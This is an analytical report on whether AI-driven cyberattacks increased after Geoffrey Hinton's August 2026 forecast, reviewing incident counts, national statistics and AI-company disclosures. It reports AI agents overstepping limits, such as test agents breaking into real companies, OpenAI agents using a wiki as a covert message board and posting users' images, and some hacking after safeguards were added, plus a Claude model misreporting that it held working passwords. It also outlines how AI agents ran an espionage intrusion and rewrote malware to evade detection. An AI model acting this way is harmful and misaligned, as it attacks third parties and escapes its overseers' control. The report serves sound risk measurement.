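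Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They had expected to replace their own cryptography in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

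Outsiders can't check the work, but an agency that doesn't sell AI models has given some confirmation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the discovery new and "valid" but not an immediate threat. The NSA had briefed his agency.

Much of the early alarm was exaggerated. The experts Geller interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they wanted businesses to change encryption methods quickly. Knodel explains in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (2026) that weakening a mathematical assumption doesn't necessarily break the product built on it. For example, cutting the computing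 time for an attack from a million years to a thousand would be a breakthrough, but it wouldn't make anyone's messages readable.

The private assessment seems to have been more worrying. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies hadn't cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this research, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

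Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, opposes slowing the research. She supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Cryptographers trust a method because many people have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her case doesn't depend on that. The two AI companies cited her argument in their joint statement.

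She is probably right that a pause by American companies wouldn't stop others for long. But the officials' fear of theft is reasonable, because attackers could use a stolen method at once while defenders need years to change their systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that an executive order signed in June gives US agencies deadlines of 2030 and 2031 to convert their most important systems, and 2035 to finish the rest.

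Announcing the remedy while keeping the attack method secret is a sensible compromise, because defenders can replace an algorithm without knowing how to attack it, while attackers need the details. Ordinary software patches rarely offer this advantage, since attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. The secrecy is imperfect because rivals now know that weaknesses exist and roughly where to look.

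Replacing old encryption methods also can't protect data that someone has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read it later. If a spy copied a hospital's encrypted records in 2026, changing the hospital's cryptography in 2027 wouldn't protect those copies.

On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some forms of lattice cryptography, which underlies several of the new post-quantum methods. Goldwasser says the attack would need astronomical resources to threaten any system in use, and the government left its lattice-based standards unchanged. But Anthropic said the results lowered its long-term confidence in lattices of that type. Defenders may have to change methods more than once, which favours organisations that can replace their cryptography quickly.

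### The transition and the long run

A simple model shows why AI might help attackers first and defenders later. Murphy and Stone summarise work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who found that extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides invest little and defenders when both invest heavily. This is because any fixed program has a limited number of flaws.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders independently find the same share of them, and defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws they find and defenders miss. If each side finds 5 per cent, attackers have about five usable flaws. At 50 per cent they have 25, at 95 per cent about five again, and at 99 per cent about one. The danger therefore rises and then falls as AI improves the search on both sides. But Hinton's premise still applies until both sides find nearly all the flaws,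 because an attacker needs only one usable flaw.

The model leaves out the flaws that new code introduces. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities into widely used software. Defenders reach the safe end of the curve only if they find flaws faster than programmers and their tools create them.

Defenders also have to keep up with the attackers. If attackers find 95 of the 100 flaws while a company fixes only five, about 90 remain usable. Murphy and Stone call such companies "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. Leading-edge organisations, by contrast, include Google, which used AI to find a flaw in a widely used database program before its release. AI might improve defence everywhere else and still leave the slow companies worse off, because criminals who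 can no longer get into a bank will look for easier targets.

Maschmeyer similarly predicts a period in which attackers exploit companies that are slow to adopt AI, followed by a lasting advantage for defenders. The largest organisations should gain most, since they have the most data for training systems to recognise intruders. By contrast, Caleb Withers, in a 2025 report for CNAS, an American think tank, finds that AI has historically helped defenders but that increasingly autonomous systems could shift the advantage to attackers. The disagreement is largely about whether agents will become good at working unnoticed. The summer's agents were mostly easy to notice, but nobody had trained them for stealth, so they are weak evidence of what a skilled attacker could build.

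*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how AI affects the number of attacks. It generally finds an increase in its risk models, because AI lets existing attackers do more and encourages new ones to try. The exception is espionage by the most capable actors, for which it estimates fewer attacks with the AI of late 2025. That fits Maschmeyer's view that elite spies have the least to gain from automation.

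Hinton's August forecast is therefore compatible with a long-run advantage for defenders. He predicted many attacks but not a permanent victory for attackers, and a few years of transition would be long enough for those attacks to occur. Whether his November warning about a blackout comes true depends more on the companies that run power systems. Lohn describes US critical infrastructure as so complex, varied and numerous that defending all of it well is difficult. Murphy and Stone find that companies generally raise security spending sharply only after an attack succeeds, which for a power company may mean after a blackout.

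## Whether attacks have increased since the forecast

Hinton didn't define an AI-driven attack, so the answer depends on what people count. Three separate counts are useful:

- AI-aided attacks, in which a person carries out the attack and uses AI for part of the work, such as writing malicious code
- AI-run attacks, in which a person chooses the target and AI carries out most of the steps without approval for each one
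- undirected attacks, in which an agent attacks a system that nobody told it to attack

The summer's test incidents were undirected attacks. This includes Anthropic's, because although people had told Claude to attack a company, nobody had chosen the real companies it broke into.

Hinton's words are broad enough to cover all three kinds of attack. The context suggests he mainly meant undirected attacks, because Egan reports that Hinton thought the summer's incidents were probably just the beginning of rogue AI hackers. AI-run attacks fit too, since his argument that an attacker needs only one success applies to any attacker. Finding some AI-aided attacks after August 2026 would do little to confirm the forecast, because Hinton had told Rogelberg a year earlier that people were already misusing AI for cyberattacks.

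A fair test of the forecast should date attacks by when they happened, not when they became public, and compare periods of equal length. An attack should count as "nasty" only if the attacker at least got in and stole, changed or disabled something. The test should also count incidents, not agents or actions. The attack on Hugging Face was one incident, but it involved about 700 agents and roughly 17,600 actions, so counting each action could turn it into thousands of attacks.

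Hinton's November warning of a large-scale incident should be assessed separately from his August forecast. The Hungarian news report *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (Szily, 2026) describes two forms the incident could take: a worldwide power cut or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. Neither had happened by early December 2026, with about 13 months left before his deadline.

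Even if a cyberattack caused a blackout, investigators would need to establish whether AI was involved before anyone could credit Hinton with predicting it. Britain and the EU blamed a unit of Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's electricity grid in December 2025. According to Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, 500,000 people could have lost power if the attack had succeeded. She doesn't mention AI being used, and states were attacking power grids long before AI agents existed.

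### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

The best-known AI-run attack, an espionage campaign using Claude Code, took place almost a year before the forecast. Anthropic detected it in mid-September 2025 and blames a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports roughly 30 targets and "a handful of successful intrusions". The company called the campaign the first documented case of a large-scale AI cyberattack without substantial human intervention.

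*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later study from Anthropic, explains how the attack worked. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary, freely available hacking tools and let it operate them. Claude scanned dozens of services open to the internet. It exploited a flaw in a public web server to send commands into the victim's internal cloud network, collected keys and access tokens there, and used them to reach more systems. It then gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records. A person directed the final step, downloading the data.

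Anthropic's most quoted figure is that AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the "tactical operations". The blog post *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (DSC, 2025) reproduces a newsletter summary that changed this to 80 to 90 per cent of "the attack". The two shares can differ. If an agent runs a thousand scans and a person makes the one decision about which database to steal, the AI has done 99.9 per cent of the operations but a smaller share of what made the attack succeed.

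The security researcher Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else. Other outsiders complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of an attacker's servers that let defenders check for the same intruder. Anthropic admitted that Claude had sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work.

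These criticisms weaken the claim that the AI was almost autonomous more than the claim that the campaign happened. Even if the AI did only 60 per cent of the work, the campaign would still count as AI-run. But the estimate of the AI's share, the number of victims and the link to China all come from one company, which had the only full record of what its model did.

### Other figures from before the forecast

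The most detailed baseline for AI-aided attacks is Guru and colleagues' analysis of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account from 0 to 100 on the attacker's intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second.

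Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. Of the 832, 560 used it to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. By this measure, AI-run attacks were still a small minority in early 2026, although the use of AI inside networks was growing.

Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a rising share of risky accounts doesn't show that, because the share would also rise if low-risk attackers had gone elsewhere. The 832 accounts include only banned accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to classify, and the researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. Claude graded the attackers' technical skill, but leaving that grade out barely changes the ranking.

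National figures count all cyberattacks, whether or not they involved AI. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes totals for each year ending 31 August. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives the figures for 2024–25, and Constantin gives those for 2025–26.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 | +6% |
| Incidents that needed the NCSC's support | 429 | 337 | −21% |
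| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 | −61% |

The number of nationally significant incidents fell by more than half in a year when AI models became much better at hacking, though it might have fallen even further without AI. Someone who had heard only about the summer's disclosures would probably have guessed that serious attacks were rising.

The NCSC's year ended 26 days after Hinton spoke, so its figures are almost entirely a baseline. That baseline is unstable, with 89 nationally significant incidents in 2023–24, 204 the next year and 80 the year after. A future rise from 80 to 160 would be within the range of recent years, so it would be weak evidence of AI's effect.

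NCSC New Zealand handled 1,164 incidents in the first quarter of 2026, only slightly more than in the previous quarter. But direct financial losses rose by 76 per cent to $5.6 million, according to the agency's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026). Individuals lost $5.2 million of that.

### Misuse reported since the forecast

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, is the fullest account of attackers using its models that year. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so nearly all of that period came before Hinton's speech.

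One case was an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents tested the group's malware against security products and rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. The people involved mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. The same group took more than 300,000 national identity records in a separate break-in at a North African government authority.

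Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One suspected affiliate broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all the work. The breach of the software provider could be counted as one attack on the provider or as about 200 attacks on its customers.

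The attackers weren't all experts. CyberScoop notes that the report also describes two Chinese undergraduates who ran an automated system for producing exploits.

In November 2025 Anthropic described one state-sponsored group using AI to run attacks. By September 2026 it said that every class of attacker it had investigated was doing so, from state services to lone individuals, and that AI had directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations in the report. This is good evidence that AI-run attacks spread between late 2025 and the summer of 2026.

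Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical, so its report isn't evidence of how common such attacks were. It also says in one place that the cyber cases come from the past six months, but dates them from December to August in another, so nobody could calculate a reliable monthly rate from them. Attackers didn't use Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models in any of the cyber cases, so the report provides little evidence of what happens when criminals get hold of the strongest models.

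### Undirected attacks reported since the forecast

*Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) described in September a growing number of illegal hacking attempts by rogue AI agents. The number of publicly known attempts was certainly growing, but their dates show that most happened before Hinton made his forecast.

| What became known | When it happened | When it came out |
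|---|---|---|
| A Claude model's break-in during a test | January 2026 | Anthropic found it in August |
| OpenAI agents' use of a German wiki as a message board | About two months, including June | September |
| Nearly a million shortened web links that OpenAI's agents created for the Hugging Face attack | 9–13 July | 25 September |
| Further hacks by OpenAI's agents | Some after OpenAI added safeguards in response to the July attack | 25 September |
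| ChatGPT users' images that OpenAI's agents posted on outside websites, in 53 instances | Listed under September 2026 | September |

Only the last two rows might include events after 5 August. The posted images breached privacy but weren't an attack on anyone's system, so they don't count. The wiki doesn't count either, unless the agents broke into it rather than just editing its pages.

The further hacks are the best candidates for attacks that came after the forecast. Ma reports that some happened after OpenAI had added its extra safeguards, but gives no dates, so they could have taken place in the last days of July, before the forecast, or in September. They show that OpenAI's first round of fixes didn't stop the problem, which supports Hinton's distrust of assurances more strongly than his forecast of an increase.

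Incident databases can help separate old events from new ones if people use the date an event happened. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* lists the Hugging Face attack as one incident, dated 11 July, with 12 reports attached. Anyone who counted the reports instead would see a series of stories running into late September. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, a machine-written entry, appeared on 1 September but describes break-ins that happened between April and July. Anyone counting by entry date would record them as happening after the speech.

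The databases can also undercount. The AI Incident Database files a case as a "variant" of an earlier incident if it has the same causes, harms and AI system. If a company's agents kept breaking out of similar tests and attacking similar targets, the main count might hardly change.

### What the official assessments say

On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that Britain could face an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, possibly within months. His warning is also a forecast, so it does not confirm Hinton's. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in the exploitation of software flaws to match the rise in discoveries.

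Discoveries of software vulnerabilities are certainly rising. Horne said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. A British government trial of frontier AI on its own networks found hundreds of potential security problems. But finding and fixing a flaw is not an attack, and defenders made many of these discoveries.

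The NCSC also thinks it "highly likely" that by 2028 criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in their cyber operations. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a chance of roughly 80 to 90 per cent. The forecast about states implies that their use of AI was not yet routine in late 2026, or at least that the agency wasn't confident it was.

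These views carry some weight because the agency has evidence that others lack. NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), its assessment of the period to 2028, draws on classified intelligence as well as industry and academic sources. The public can't check the classified intelligence. The agency also has some stake in the matter, since it is about to build a £70 million centre for finding vulnerabilities with AI.

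An earlier NCSC assessment had predicted that AI would "almost certainly" make cyber threats more frequent and intense by 2027. Hinton's forecast was therefore close to the British government's existing view, except for his emphasis on rogue AI. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is more measured than Horne's speech, and predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient without changing their goals much.

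### Why it is hard to tell whether AI was involved

A company that finds an intruder on its network can usually see what the intruder did but not whether a person or a model chose each step. Attackers rarely reveal their tools. Malware that a model wrote runs like any other malware, and a careful person can also write a phishing email with perfect grammar.

An attack's speed is a clue that AI was involved, but not proof, because for decades ordinary scripts have sent requests faster than people can type. The rate of requests in the 2025 campaign, which Anthropic described as physically impossible for people, therefore shows automation but not necessarily AI.

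How attackers got in is also weak evidence of whether AI has changed much, because attacks that use AI can begin in familiar ways. Constantin reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large British organisations began with flaws in public-facing software, phishing, misused accounts or exploited remote services. Those categories would have included both Claude's 2025 break-in through a public web server and the attacks by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, who relied heavily on stolen credentials.

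Investigators who suspect AI was involved in an attack may have nowhere to record it. Security teams describe attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. Guru and colleagues fitted all 13,873 actions they observed into the catalogue, but found that it had no entry for an AI directing a whole attack or deciding for itself where to go next. The 2025 campaign used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk attackers in their data, so it would have looked unremarkable in a standard report.

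AI companies can see the instructions attackers give their models, which victims can't. Anthropic says the Russian group used a method of delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi that Microsoft had described in July. Together, the two companies' accounts reveal more than either does alone. But an AI company sees only activity on its own services, and an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no record with any company. Anthropic's bans may push attackers towards such models, in which case it could catch fewer attackers even as attacks increase.

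An AI company can also misread the activity it sees. Attackers in the ShinyHunters cases stole a victim's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The activity would at first have appeared to the AI company to come from the victim.

Commercial motives also affect the public record. Security vendors sell more protection when customers fear AI, so they have a reason to blame AI for attacks that a person could have carried out. Victims may prefer that explanation too, because a breach by new technology is less embarrassing than one caused by a guessed password.

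The number of known attacks can rise because companies disclose more of them, even if the actual number stays the same. Suppose agents break into ten outside systems every month and the public hears about one. If companies then look harder and disclose five, the known number rises fivefold. Something like this probably happened after July, when OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its old test runs.

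Delays in discovery and disclosure, by contrast, lower the count for the most recent months. Anthropic took about two months to publish its findings on the 2025 campaign and about seven to discover the January break-in. With similar delays, an attack in October 2026 might become public any time between December and May 2027, so a count made in early December is bound to be too low.

### The result for each count

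| Count | Before the forecast | From 5 August to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-aided attacks | Probably increased | Too little to tell |
| AI-run attacks | Increased | Too little to tell |
| Undirected attacks | Probably increased | Too little to tell; some may have happened |
| Serious attacks of all kinds, in Britain | Fell in the year to August | No figures yet |

The evidence is therefore consistent with Hinton's forecast but can't confirm it. The clearest increase, in AI-run attacks, was under way before he spoke.

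The known undirected attacks came mostly from cyber evaluations and training, and the companies halted or restricted much of that work after July. Fewer attacks in the autumn might therefore only mean that fewer agents had the chance to carry one out. A useful count would need the date of every unsanctioned break-in and the number of runs in which one could have occurred. AISI and Anthropic have each published something close to this for a set of tests. OpenAI could improve the record by publishing the dates of the hacks it disclosed on 25 September.

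To show whether AI-aided attacks have increased, the large AI companies would have to publish regular counts of the accounts they ban for hacking, all using the same definition. They would also have to publish their user numbers, since the number of criminals on a service may well grow in proportion to its customers.

Neither set of figures would include attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. The best data on AI-run attacks would come from a random sample of break-ins, including those not suspected of involving AI, in which investigators always recorded whether they found signs of it. Police could add evidence from computers they seize from criminals, one of the few ways to see how privately run models are used.

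The NCSC's figures for September 2026 to August 2027 will be the first to cover nearly a full year after the forecast. The agency will publish them in autumn 2027 if it keeps to its usual timetable. They will show whether Britain had the unprecedented rise that Horne predicted, but they will be a much better test of Hinton's forecast if the agency also records how many of the incidents involved AI.
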